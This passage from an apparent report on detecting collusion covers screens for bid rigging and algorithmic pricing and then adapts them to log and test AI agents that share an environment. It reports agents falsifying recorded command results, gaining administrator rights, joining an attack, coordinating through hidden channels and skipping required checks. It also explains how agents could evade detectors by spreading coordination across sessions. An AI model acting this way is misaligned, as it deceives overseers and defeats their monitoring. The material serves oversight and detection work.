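where the reserve price is the most that the buyer will pay. The margin is negative for winners and positive for losers. Close results should be common, but there were strikingly few margins near zero. Chassang and colleagues call these absent close results "missing bids".

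Their argument that competition cannot produce an extreme version of this pattern needs very little information about the firms. Let D(b) be a firm's chance of winning with bid b, and let c be its cost. If b is the most profitable bid, then no higher bid b′ can have a greater expected profit:

(b − c) D(b) ≥ (b′ − c) D(b′)

Rearranging gives

b D(b) − b′ D(b′) ≥ c [D(b) − D(b′)]

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because costs are not negative and a higher bid never wins more often. So b D(b) must be at least as large as b′ D(b′), which means that raising a bid by 1% must reduce the chance of winning by about 1% or more.

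Suppose a firm that bids 100 for a contract wins 30% of the time, and would still win 29.9% of the time at 101 because close results are rare. Bidding 101 would raise its expected revenue from 30 to about 30.2 and slightly reduce the work it expects to do, so the firm should have bid more, whatever its costs.

Lower bids also looked attractive, because losing bids clustered so closely behind the gap that a 2% cut would have more than quadrupled a firm's average chance of winning. Unless profit margins were very thin, a firm bidding competitively would have made that cut.

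Evidence from investigations also supports collusion as the explanation. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data, and the gap disappeared afterwards in three of them. The fourth group initially denied the charges and seems to have kept colluding for some time. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because the gap was much smaller among low bids and after the investigations.

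Failing the test does not prove collusion. Firms can make mistakes, and the model assumes that winning one contract does not change a firm's costs on the next, which might not hold for a firm short of staff. For this reason, Chassang and colleagues also estimate the smallest share of bids that must have been non-competitive, so that an authority can start with the worst cases.

### Auditing a pricing program by its regret

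A pricing program may set thousands of prices a day, which gives an auditor enough data to check its choices in detail. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose measuring a seller's regret, meaning how much more it would have earned by replacing some of its prices with others:

regret = max<sub>σ</sub> (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> [u<sub>t</sub>(σ(p<sub>t</sub>)) − u<sub>t</sub>(p<sub>t</sub>)]

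Here T is the number of rounds, p<sub>t</sub> is the seller's price in round t, and u<sub>t</sub>(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round with rivals' prices unchanged. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example by changing every 2.05 to 1.50. The auditor looks for the rule with the largest average gain. For a program that picks prices at random, the full definition averages over the prices it might have picked. A seller passes if its regret shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

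In Lee's four-seller market, a seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 gained 0.14 in that period. If all four charged 2.05 throughout, each seller's regret would be at least 0.14 per round, so all four would fail the test. At the competitive price of 1.33, each seller's regret would be zero by definition. The calculation leaves out later punishment by rivals because the threat of it may be what keeps the price high.

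The auditor also needs to know what the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. To allow an estimate, the seller's program varies its prices at random and logs the probability of each one. If it charges 1.50 in a randomly chosen twentieth of rounds, the auditor can multiply the sales in those rounds by 20 to estimate what the seller would have sold if it had charged that price in every round. The original audit required every possible price to have some chance of being used. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement, but for prices that a seller never charges, the auditor assumes the highest regret that the data allow.

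They also show why the rule must be able to replace each price separately. A weaker, more common measure compares a seller's record only with how it would have done by charging the best single price throughout. Two sellers can both do well on that measure while one steers the other into charging prices above the competitive level.

The audit needs data from only one seller, and it does not penalise sellers for responding to the same information. For example, hotels that all charge more on weekdays, when demand is higher, can pass. The audit also does not need to settle whether Q-learning programs punish price cuts or merely fail to learn, since a program stuck at an unprofitable price has high regret in either case. This means it will also fail some sellers that are merely incompetent. Hartline and colleagues accept this on the grounds that good pricing programs are readily available.

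Unknown costs are a more serious weakness. An auditor who does not know a seller's cost must pass the seller if any plausible cost would make its regret low. Lee's sellers had a cost of 1, but under that market's demand formula, a seller with a cost of about 1.74 would do best by charging 2.05 when its rivals charge 2.05. If the auditor thinks such a cost is possible, the colluding seller passes. Simulated Q-learning sellers failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the range of possible costs was wide. The method also needs a lot of data, which limits it mainly to busy online markets.

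### Questioning a program directly

Sometimes an authority can test the pricing programs directly. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, consider an auditor who can give two pricing programs any pair of past prices and see what each would charge next. The auditor draws a point for each pair of prices and an arrow to the pair that would follow it.

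With two sellers and three possible prices each, there are nine possible pairs of prices. In one competitive example, all nine lead directly to the pair in which both prices are low. In two collusive examples, prices settle at a higher pair, but from seven of the other eight pairs they pass through the low pair first. This detour is the punishment for a price cut, and an auditor can recognise the pattern without knowing costs, demand or even which prices are high.

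Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured how many paths pass through the busiest point on the way to where prices settle. In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with fifteen prices each, this and two similar measures had correlations with the profit-gain index whose absolute values were between 0.57 and 0.67. The measures can help regulators choose which programs to examine, but the correlations are too weak to decide a case.

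The method also misses sellers that would respond to a price cut by keeping prices low forever. Play never returns to the high price, so most of the graph looks competitive. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 stable outcomes that the method treated as competitive involved such sellers. The method requires a program with a manageable number of situations and one fixed response to each. A language-model agent would be much harder to map because it may respond to its whole transcript and vary its answers.

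### Evasion and common costs

A cartel that knows the tests can try to pass them. Bajari and Ye give the example of a cartel in which each firm calculates its competitive bid and submits 1.1 times that amount. The bids in the first invented tender would become 99, 110, 121 and 132. The coefficient of variation would stay at 12.3% and the ratio at 1, and the bids would also pass the tests for independence and interchangeability. Competing firms would bid exactly the same amounts if all their costs were 10% higher, so only outside information about costs could expose the cartel.

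Firms adapt to screens in practice. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that after an intervention, firms stopped failing a screen but seem to have kept colluding and hidden the evidence.

But even a screen that catches nobody can make collusion harder, because a cartel has to change its bids to evade it. To fill the gap in the Japanese data, a cartel would have to place cover bids just above the designated winner's, where a small mistake or a little cheating would give the contract to the wrong firm. Pricing everything at 1.1 times the competitive bid also leaves each member tempted to undercut the others, and the cartel gives up control over who wins.

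The opposite error is to flag firms that merely share a cost. Suppose a new rule requires a sealant that costs each firm in the first tender 120, and each adds that amount to its bid. The bids become 210, 220, 230 and 240. Their standard deviation is unchanged but their mean more than doubles, so the coefficient of variation falls from 12.3% to 5.7%. This drop is larger than the halving that Imhof and Wallimann treat as a warning sign, even though the firms have not coordinated.

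The ratio of the gap to the losers' standard deviation is still 1, so a second screen would cast doubt on the first. A shared cost that varies between contracts can also make honest firms' bids rise and fall together, and so fail the independence test. The analyst can correct for this by estimating a separate average for each contract. The missing-bids test is less vulnerable because its reasoning holds for any pattern of costs, including those the analyst cannot see. Agreement between tests that react differently to common causes is therefore much stronger evidence than one extreme result.

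### Signals in public records

In three American cases from the 1990s, competitors coordinated through records that the whole industry could read. The signal was in details that a test of average prices or spreads would not measure.

In 1996 and 1997 the Federal Communications Commission auctioned 1,479 mobile-phone licences over many rounds and published the bids after each one. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars. U S West, which was competing with McLeod for licence 378 in Rochester, Minnesota, bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa that McLeod had seemed certain to win. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that the bids were retaliation for its bidding on Rochester, and it stopped bidding there. The economists Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz later found that six of the 153 bidders regularly sent signals through such digits or through retaliatory bids. Those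 six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. The Commission later made bidders choose from a list of set amounts, so they could no longer put licence numbers in their bids.

US airlines filed their fares in a shared database run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. A fare could include start and end dates for sales and a footnote code. An airline could announce an increase for a future date and withdraw it, without losing any sales, if rivals did not file the same increase. It could also respond to a rival's discount on one route by cutting fares on another route that mattered to the rival, using the codes to link the two. The Justice Department sued eight airlines and the database company in 1992. By 1994 all of them had settled and accepted limits on such announcements and codes.

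Dealers on the NASDAQ stock market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that, for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents.

Dealers on other American exchanges regularly used odd eighths for similar shares, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that dealers avoided them because they liked round numbers. When newspapers reported the finding in May 1994, dealers in several leading shares, including Microsoft, began using odd eighths almost at once. Government investigators later obtained recordings of dealers pressuring others who had narrowed the gap between their buying and selling prices, and 24 firms settled with the Justice Department in 1996.

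The spare digits in U S West's bids and the rarity of odd-eighth quotes on NASDAQ were useful evidence because there was little ordinary business reason for either. The three cases differ in how explicit the coordination was. U S West used the digits to send a message to one rival, whereas a NASDAQ dealer could follow the convention just by watching other dealers' quotes. Only the recordings showed that some dealers had enforced it.

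### What courts require beyond parallel conduct

Firms that raise prices together, each expecting the others to follow, usually commit no offence unless they have agreed to do so. In the United States, according to Hartline and colleagues, some rulings from the 1930s and 1940s found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement, but courts have since come to require one. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

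Courts have practical reasons for this rule. Tacit collusion is hard to tell apart from independent decisions by firms that take their rivals into account. It is also hard to forbid, since a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when it sets prices.

A court can still infer an agreement from parallel conduct if additional evidence, known as "plus factors", makes independent action unlikely. One example is records of contact between the firms, such as the recordings of NASDAQ dealers. Another is conduct that would have cost a firm money unless it expected its rivals to cooperate. Missing bids are evidence of such conduct.

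In the Brindisi electricity case, the Italian authority did not charge two producers with collusion because it found no explicit communication between them. In 2016 the larger producer began holding back power from the day-ahead market on its own, and the other then joined in. The grid operator's last-minute costs were €320 million higher than in the previous year. The authority instead pursued the producers for their individual conduct. The members of the 2010 Campania cartel had behaved in much the same way, but they had exchanged secret messages, and the authority convicted all of them.

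Hartline and colleagues propose requiring sellers that use pricing programs to log their prices, their sales and the probability of each price, and making failure of the regret audit itself a violation. An authority would then not need to prove an agreement. It would still have to investigate what each seller's costs could reasonably be, because a seller that can plausibly claim high costs can pass the audit while charging a collusive price.

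## Logging the shared environment and testing the logs

Investigators of bid rigging can usually get the bids, because public buyers keep them. But an overseer of AI agents has to decide beforehand what to record, and no later test can detect coordination through a part of the environment that wasn't logged.

### An inventory of traces

The overseer starts by listing every place where one agent's action can change what another agent sees. Some are less obvious than files, task boards and shared documents. METR found that the agents in the package-store case used the property fields of cached files, in addition to directory names. They also requested web pages with invented names, which left those names in the cache.

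For the four coding agents, part of the inventory might look like this:

| Place | What one agent does | What another agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| Directory listing | Creates `quick_tests.txt` | The file's name, even without opening it |
| Package cache | Installs a package | That somebody has already fetched it |
| Shared error page | Makes a request that fails | The text of the failed request |
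| Web address | Searches a shop's site | A permanent page with the query in its address |
| Test server | Starts a long test | A longer queue |

Permissions are a poor guide to what belongs on the list. The agents in the wiki case used their read access to write, according to collusion.wiki.

An overseer can check the inventory with two test accounts. The overseer performs each action that the agents may take from one account, compares what is visible from the other before and after, and adds anything that changes to the inventory. This check will not find a channel that agents open by gaining new access rights, so the overseer should repeat it whenever the software or the permissions change.

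### What a log entry needs

Here is an invented log for the repository:

| Time | Agent and task | Artifact | Action | Content before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | A, login page | `quick_tests.txt` | Write | No file → 12 tests |
| 10:40:35 | B, search | `quick_tests.txt` | Read | 12 tests, unchanged |
| 10:41:02 | B, search | Test program | Run | 12 of 300 tests run |
| 11:20:09 | C, billing | `quick_tests.txt` | Write | 12 tests → 10 tests |

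Each entry should also record the model and its version. The overseer can then use these, along with the task, to choose which isolated runs to use as the baseline.

Recording reads matters as much as recording writes. If the log omits reads, nobody can tell whether agent B opened agent A's file before running the same twelve tests. Directory listings should count as reads too, since a file name can carry a message. Storing the content before and after each write shows which version an agent later read.

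Logs need to record the time of each action exactly enough to show whether an agent read something before or after it made a decision. The transcripts that METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct the missing times, and they checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.

The server that runs the shared environment should write the log, because an agent may be able to alter its own records. METR found that agents had falsified the recorded result of a command in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all the cases it found were small trials. By 19 July, agents also had administrator rights on the system that ran the package store, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the board much, but cannot rule it out. Sending each entry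 immediately to storage that agents cannot reach would remove most of this doubt.

METR tested how complete its records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because their transcripts had gaps, METR could see only a little over 90% of the activity. An overseer could run the same check every week. An artifact with no matching log entry means either the log or the inventory has a gap.

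### How attribution gets lost

If the four coding agents share one login, the log shows a single user who writes a list of tests, reads it and runs those tests, which looks like one agent using its own notes. The overseer cannot compare the agents because the log does not separate them.

Names that agents choose for themselves are an unreliable way to tell them apart. PHASEONE10841, the agent that started OpenAI's main message board, named itself after its task. Another agent with the same task also took a name beginning with PHASEONE, and METR at first thought the word referred to a phase of a project. It is safer for the system that launches the agents to give each one its own login and record which agent received it.

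Deletion can destroy the evidence even when every agent has its own login. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages from the store after the outage of 4 July. Clearing a message store may be the right way to stop agents from using it, but the overseer should save a copy first.

The pages that survive a partial deletion can also be misleading. The wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so a copy made halfway through would have contained mainly pages with names from the end of the alphabet. Another site that the agents used, Fractal, saved only edits longer than 100 characters. Collusion.wiki reports that some deleted pages are unrecoverable because of such rules. An investigator may need the short edits, since an agent can acknowledge a message in a few characters.

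Logs also have to be kept long enough. If OpenAI had kept logs for only 30 days, the oldest log available when it shut down the message boards in July would have dated from about 20 June, more than a month after the first note.

### What carries over from markets

With a usable log, the overseer can adapt the screens that regulators apply to bids and prices.

| In a market | Among agents | Main difficulty |
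|---|---|---|
| Bid or price | The agent's choice, such as which tests to run | Many choices are not numbers, so they have no mean or standard deviation |
| Cost | Difficulty of the task | The overseer has to estimate it, preferably from isolated runs |
| Tender | Job | A tender usually has one winner, but every agent can complete its job |
| Low spread among bids | Unusually uniform output | Copies of one model produce similar output without coordinating |
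| Bids that are independent after allowing for cost | Choices that are independent after allowing for difficulty | Other shared influences may remain |

The screen for low spread transfers least well from firms to AI agents, because copies of a model may lack the cost differences that spread out competing firms' bids. Uniform output is suspicious only if it is more uniform than the output of agents run in isolation.

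Tests that depend on profit usually fail here. The missing-bids test and the regret audit both identify firms that are passing up money, but skipping a check has no monetary value. If the agents are trying to earn a score, that score could stand in for profit. However, agents may be wrong about how the scoring works, as OpenAI's agents were when they tried to fool a check that the company was not running. An auditor who calculated regret from the real scoring would then misjudge what the agents were trying to do.

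One idea from competition law still applies when there are no prices. Courts look for conduct that would cost a firm money unless its rivals cooperated. METR describes agents on the message board that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Some had little of their budget left, and other agents had recruited them for this purpose. Similarity alone does not easily explain this behavior, because the benefit went to other agents.

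### A worked test: skipping the same checks

The test for independence after allowing for cost translates best. In an invented example, agents E and F separately review the same 200 code changes. Their instructions require a slow security scan of each change, but either agent can skip it. In isolated runs, each agent skips the scan on 50% of the 100 hard changes and 10% of the 100 easy ones. When they share an environment, they both skip the scan on the same 40 changes.

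Each agent's overall skip rate is 30%. An overseer who ignored difficulty would expect 200 × 0.30², or 18, joint skips. Allowing for difficulty gives

100 × 0.50² + 100 × 0.10² = 25 + 1 = 26

The expected number rises because both agents tend to skip scans on hard changes. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation is

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 4.4

The observed 40 is 14 above the expected 26. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation gives a z-score of about 3.2. Independent agents would reach 40 or more only about once in 560 attempts.

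If difficulty is ignored, the expected number of joint skips is 18, but pairs of agents that aren't coordinating average 26. A test based on the lower figure would flag more than half of these pairs at the usual 5% significance level.

Two levels of difficulty may still be too few. Suppose that 50 of the "hard" changes are very hard, and each agent skips the scan on 80% of them, while it skips the scan on 20% of the other 50. The average for hard changes is still 50%, but the expected number of joint skips is now

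50 × 0.80² + 50 × 0.20² + 1 = 35

The standard deviation is 3.8, so 40 gives a z-score of 1.3. The evidence is now much weaker, although neither agent's behavior has changed. Before relying on a z-score like the original 3.2, the overseer should run each job in isolation many times, or at least sort the jobs into narrower categories.

### Twenty agents make 190 pairs

If the company has 20 such agents, there are 190 pairs to compare (20 × 19 / 2). Even if all the agents are independent, at least one pair will reach 40 joint skips in roughly one of every three or four such groups.

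The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, we test each pair at 0.05 / 190, or about 0.00026. This corresponds to a z-score of 3.47, so a pair needs 26 + 3.47 × 4.4, or about 42, joint skips. An exact calculation gives 43, because the bell curve slightly understates the chance of very high counts. The pair with 40 joint skips no longer qualifies under either threshold.

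The correction also makes real coordination harder to detect. Suppose E and F copy each other on half the hard changes and decide independently on the rest. They would average 38.5 joint skips and usually go undetected. More data would help, because with 800 changes in the same proportions, the threshold would be about 135 joint skips and this pair would average 154.

Another way to regain sensitivity is to compare fewer pairs. If the log shows that agents in only ten pairs had read one another's files, the overseer can test only those ten. The threshold then falls to 38 or 39, so 40 joint skips would be enough. But the overseer must choose the pairs from the record of reads before looking at the skips. If the overseer instead picked the ten pairs with the most joint skips, correcting for ten comparisons would be too little, because the selection had already compared all the pairs. A flagged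 pair is still only a lead, since most flags can be false if coordination is rare.

### Shuffling the log

A permutation test shuffles the data to estimate what the results would look like if the agents acted independently. The overseer keeps E's record as it is and randomly reassigns F's skipped scans among changes of the same difficulty. The overseer then counts the joint skips after each of, say, 10,000 shuffles and compares those counts with the real 40. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(number of shuffles + 1), so the test needs at least 3,799 shuffles to be able to meet the threshold for 190 pairs.

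Shuffling changes where F's skips fall but not how many there are. If each agent skipped 50 hard scans and 10 easy ones, the shuffled records would average 26 joint skips with a standard deviation of 2.7, so the real count of 40 would be more than five standard deviations above that average. If each had skipped 65 hard scans and 10 easy ones, the shuffled records would average 43, and a count of 40 would be unremarkable.

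In that second case, the agents skipped more often than in isolation, but they did not match each other more often than expected from their totals. A file describing the scan as useless could cause this by raising both agents' skip rates. The permutation test would not detect it, so the overseer should also compare each agent's total with its totals from isolated runs.

A shuffle must also preserve any common cause it is not meant to test. If a slow server led both agents to skip more scans in the afternoon, moving F's afternoon skips to the morning would make the real record look coordinated by comparison. Shuffling only within the same hour and difficulty level avoids this.

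### Mutual information

Counting joint skips misses agents that coordinate by taking turns. If exactly one of E and F scanned each hard change, there would be no joint skips on hard changes at all, yet each agent's choice would reveal the other's. Mutual information measures this kind of dependence in either direction:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log<sub>2</sub> [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is how often a pair of choices occurs, and p(x) p(y) is how often it would occur if the choices were independent. The result is zero for independent choices. For two agents that each skip half the time, the maximum is 1 bit, reached when they always match or always take turns. If E and F each skipped half of 100 hard scans, with both skipping 39, neither skipping another 39, and only one of them skipping each of the remaining 22, the result would be 0.24 bits.

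Common causes also raise mutual information. Pooling the hard and easy changes gives 0.025 bits for two agents that decide independently, because both respond to difficulty. The estimate is also biased upwards in small samples. Two independent agents that each skip half the time would average about 0.007 bits over 100 changes, and roughly ten times as much over ten changes. The overseer should calculate mutual information separately for each level of difficulty and compare each result with the values from shuffled records.

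Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, proposed testing for collusion by measuring the mutual information between players' actions. The method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated games of Rock Paper Scissors, where players move simultaneously, and they report that it also worked in poker, where players move in turn and cannot see one another's cards. The method suits these games because most such games forbid players to share information, and because good opponents, unlike copies of one coding agent, have little reason to match one another.

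### Ten agents guessing a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested for coordination among language-model agents that could not communicate directly. In groups of ten, GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number between 0 and 50, trying to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. If all ten respond to "too high" in the same way, the total tends to swing back and forth past the target, so the agents do better by playing different roles.

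Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The plain version explained the game and recommended a binary search, which means guessing the middle of the remaining range. The second version also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

Riedl's main measure was synergy, the information that two agents provide together but neither provides alone. For example, if a lamp is on only when exactly one of two switches is up, you have to see both switches to know whether it is on. Riedl measured how well two agents' current guesses jointly predicted their next two guesses, beyond what either agent's guess could predict alone. This is a form of time-delayed mutual information.

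Riedl compared the results with two kinds of shuffled data. Swapping guesses among agents within a round tests whether it matters which agent made which guess, as it would if agents had settled into roles. Shifting the guesses in time disrupts agents' responses to one another from round to round.

About 32% of the groups showed significant synergy, compared with 5% expected by chance. The share was 37% with the plain instructions, 44% with personas, and 18% with personas and the instruction to think about others. A second measure tested whether the group's total predicted its own future better than the individual guesses did. Only 3.5% of groups passed that test on their own, fewer than chance would produce, although a test that combined all the groups was highly significant. An overseer usually has one suspicious group rather than 600, so the second measure would be of little use.

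The choice of baseline mattered even more. The message "too high" is a common cause, because all ten agents receive it and may lower their guesses without considering one another. Riedl therefore simulated agents that ignored the others and just carried out a binary search, then subtracted their behavior from the real agents'. In a version of the analysis that sorted guesses into three levels, this reversed the results:

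| Instructions | p-value after removing a straight-line trend | p-value after removing simulated binary search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Every group except the agents told to think about others showed synergy against the simpler baseline, but only those agents showed it against the stricter one. Riedl considers the stricter baseline the better test of coordination, which seems right, but a p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence after so many tests. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) repeats the finding that the plain groups had strong synergy, but the stricter comparison gives good reason to doubt that those agents were coordinating.

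The groups' success rates also did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Statistical dependence between agents is not enough to establish collusion, because it does not show that they gained anything from it.

### Whether reading predicts the next action

None of these tests uses the most valuable part of the log, the record of who read what before acting. Suppose F opened E's notes before deciding on 40 of the hard changes and skipped the scan on 30 of those (75%). On the other 60 hard changes, it decided without opening the notes and skipped the scan on 20 (33%). A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

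But F chose when to read, as did the wiki agents that Lütje studied. Being stuck might make F both open the notes and skip scans.

The log allows two further checks. One is to look at the changes where F opened the notes only after deciding whether to scan. If F also skipped 75% of those scans, the notes cannot be the reason, because F had not yet read them.

The other check uses changes in the artifact. In the invented log for the repository, C cut the list from twelve tests to ten at 11:20. If other agents are following the list, those that read it before 11:20 should tend to run all twelve tests, and those that read it later should tend to run the remaining ten. Difficulty or a habit of reading notes when stuck would not explain a switch from twelve to exactly those ten. The overseer can make this comparison only if the log includes precise times and the content of each version.

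### Graphs of agents and artifacts

Comparing every pair on every kind of choice becomes impractical when there are thousands of agents. Researchers who study coordinated accounts on social media face the same problem, and their solution is to link accounts that share unusual traces. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the method, which carries over to agents as follows:

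1. Choose a type of trace, such as files opened, and leave out agents with too little activity to judge.
2. Link each agent to every artifact it touched, giving less weight to popular artifacts.
3. Link agents to one another according to how similar their sets of artifacts are.
4. Drop the weak links and look for groups among the agents that remain connected.

A common way to reduce the influence of popular artifacts is to weight each one by the natural logarithm of the total number of agents divided by the number that touched it. With 20 agents, a file that all of them opened gets a weight of zero, one that four opened gets 1.6, and one that only two opened gets 2.3.

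Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to 2,945 Twitter accounts that had posted images about protests in Hong Kong. They found three clusters, with 315 accounts in total, whose members shared many of the same images. One cluster supported the protests and two opposed them.

In one study, Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest group on one day contained 404 accounts, all of which had posted through the same gun-control app. The app was a common cause of the matching hashtags, and agents that run on the same software could form a similar group. They note that their method does not reveal the intent or the mechanism behind coordination.

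Some settings that researchers use for social media would be wrong for small groups of agents. In two studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% of links. With 190 pairs, that rule would pick out one pair every time, even if no agents were coordinating. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) ignores items that fewer than five accounts used. That would exclude the list of twelve tests, which only four agents used. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) looks for accounts with strong links to many other well-connected accounts. This suits a large campaign but could miss two agents that coordinate only with each other.

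Pacheco and colleagues suggest shuffling the links between accounts and traces to calculate how often each similarity would arise by chance, though they did not do this. For agents, the overseer should shuffle links only among agents with similar tasks, because two agents fixing the login page will open many of the same files even if they aren't coordinating.

An overseer who runs the environment also has an advantage over researchers outside a social network, because the overseer can log who read an artifact as well as who wrote it. Drawing an arrow from each writer to each later reader shows which way influence could have travelled. If the agents shared a login, the overseer can instead link the artifacts to one another. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) describes researchers who connected hashtags that appeared in the same posts and found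 suspicious clusters without starting from the accounts. Similarly, files that name one another or share an odd format could reveal a message board.

### Combining the tests

A detector that combines several signals might catch coordination that each signal would miss alone. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes one for agents that belong to different companies, where the overseer can see only their outputs, tool calls and timing. It combines mutual information across repeated runs, a permutation test that shuffles the agents' identities, and changes in wording, timing and tool use. The overseer would run the detector on innocent episodes and set the alarm threshold so that it flagged no more than a chosen share of them. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 episodes requires about 1,000 innocent episodes.

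Ghanem states that all the numbers in the results tables are placeholders, to be replaced once someone has run the experiments. The paper therefore describes a design and provides no evidence that the detector works.

Ghanem also describes an earlier detector, *Audit the Whisper* (2025), which likewise relies on mutual information and needs only the agents' visible behaviour. Its tests used hidden codes from a fixed family and agents without tools, so they provide little evidence about agents that can create files or switch to a different kind of code.

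Ghanem's mathematical argument does not depend on the missing experiments. If ε measures how much coordination changes the agents' observable behaviour, no test can detect more than this share of real cases:

false-positive rate + √(ε / 2)

When ε is 0.005 for a single decision, even the best possible test does at most 5 percentage points better than flagging cases at random. But ε adds up over independent decisions, so after 100 of them it is 0.5 and the limit rises to 50 percentage points. Agents can therefore hide by spreading their coordination over many sessions if the overseer analyses each session separately. To counter this, Ghanem suggests joining the records of each agent's sessions before testing them, which requires each agent to keep the same identity across sessions.

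## Changing the environment to see whether behaviour changes

In the invented example of security scans, agent F skipped more scans after opening E's notes, but being stuck could have led it both to open the notes and to skip the scans. Collecting more of the same data would measure the pattern more exactly without explaining it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) makes the general point that a reader of finished transcripts cannot tell a cause of an agent's behaviour from something that occurred alongside it.

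OpenAI's package-store case has the same gap. METR counted 533 agents active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody can tell from any log how many of them would have joined the attack if they had never seen the board.

An intervention test changes only what agents can see. For example, the overseer could hide E's notes in a randomly chosen half of the runs. F would get stuck on hard changes about equally often in both halves, so being stuck could not explain a difference between the halves larger than chance would produce.

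### Messages that affect nobody

A message can carry information without influencing the agent that receives it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what its receiver does.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of simple learning agents to play games whose payoffs changed every round. Before moving, each agent sent the other a symbol. The symbols predicted the senders' moves far better than random symbols would have, so anyone who read the logs might have concluded that the agents were announcing their plans. But when the researchers changed the symbol an agent received, its choice of move stayed practically the same in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

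In another experiment, researchers trained agents while replacing every symbol with a random one before the other agent saw it. The senders' original symbols still predicted their moves, even though those symbols could not have helped the other agent. This happened because a single neural network produced both the symbol and the move. With separate networks, the relationship almost vanished.

Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication as a direct measure of listening. It is the mutual information between the message and the receiver's action, calculated from what the receiver does when the experimenter sets the message. Suppose a sender is equally likely to write "the slow tests are broken" or "the slow tests work", and the receiver skips the slow tests 90% of the time after the first message and 10% of the time after the second. The influence is 0.53 bits. If the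 receiver skipped them half the time after either message, the influence would be zero.

Agents can also influence each other through ordinary actions. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) measured this influence by comparing an agent's response to another agent's action with its average response to the actions the other could have taken instead. They rewarded agents for having this influence. In one game, a rewarded agent learned to move only when it was going to collect an apple, so a neighbour could tell from its movement that there was an apple out of sight.

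### Withholding the notes

In a hypothetical trial, a company starts four coding agents in each of 200 copies of a repository. In 100 randomly chosen copies, the agents can read one another's notes. In the other 100, each agent has a notes folder that looks the same but contains only its own notes. All four agents choose the same testing plan in 62 of the copies with shared notes and 45 of those without.

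The difference is 17 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) = 0.070

so the 95% interval is 17 ± 13.6, or about 3 to 31 points. The notes probably had some effect, but the trial measures its size poorly. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many runs.

If the estimates are right, the 45% rate means that about 45 of the 62 matches would have happened without shared notes, and the trial does not show which ones. An overseer therefore cannot use the trial to accuse the agents in any particular run.

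Removing an artifact cleanly can require more than deleting its file, because other files may still refer to it. If one still contains the instruction "use the list in `quick_tests.txt`", agents may waste time looking for the list, and the overseer would be measuring the effect of a broken reference. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) measured the effect of such mismatches between records and the environment. Adding a record that a step had succeeded lowered agents' task success by 17 points when the step had not taken effect, and raised it by 10 points when it had.

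Withholding notes also doesn't show why agents wrote them. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra agents holding half of a calculation saved it in all 50 runs where others could see the data store and in all 50 where nobody else could. The agents could not tell which kind of store they had, so some may still have hoped for a reader. But they behaved as an agent keeping notes for itself would, even though the notes had a large effect on others.

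The overseer can remove artifacts one at a time to find out which one affects behaviour. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with search results, deleting one of the ten documents shown to an agent and then continuing the run from that step with everything earlier unchanged. Removing one artifact at a time can miss those that substitute for each other, since removing either of two identical lists might change nothing.

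### Why whole environments must be randomised

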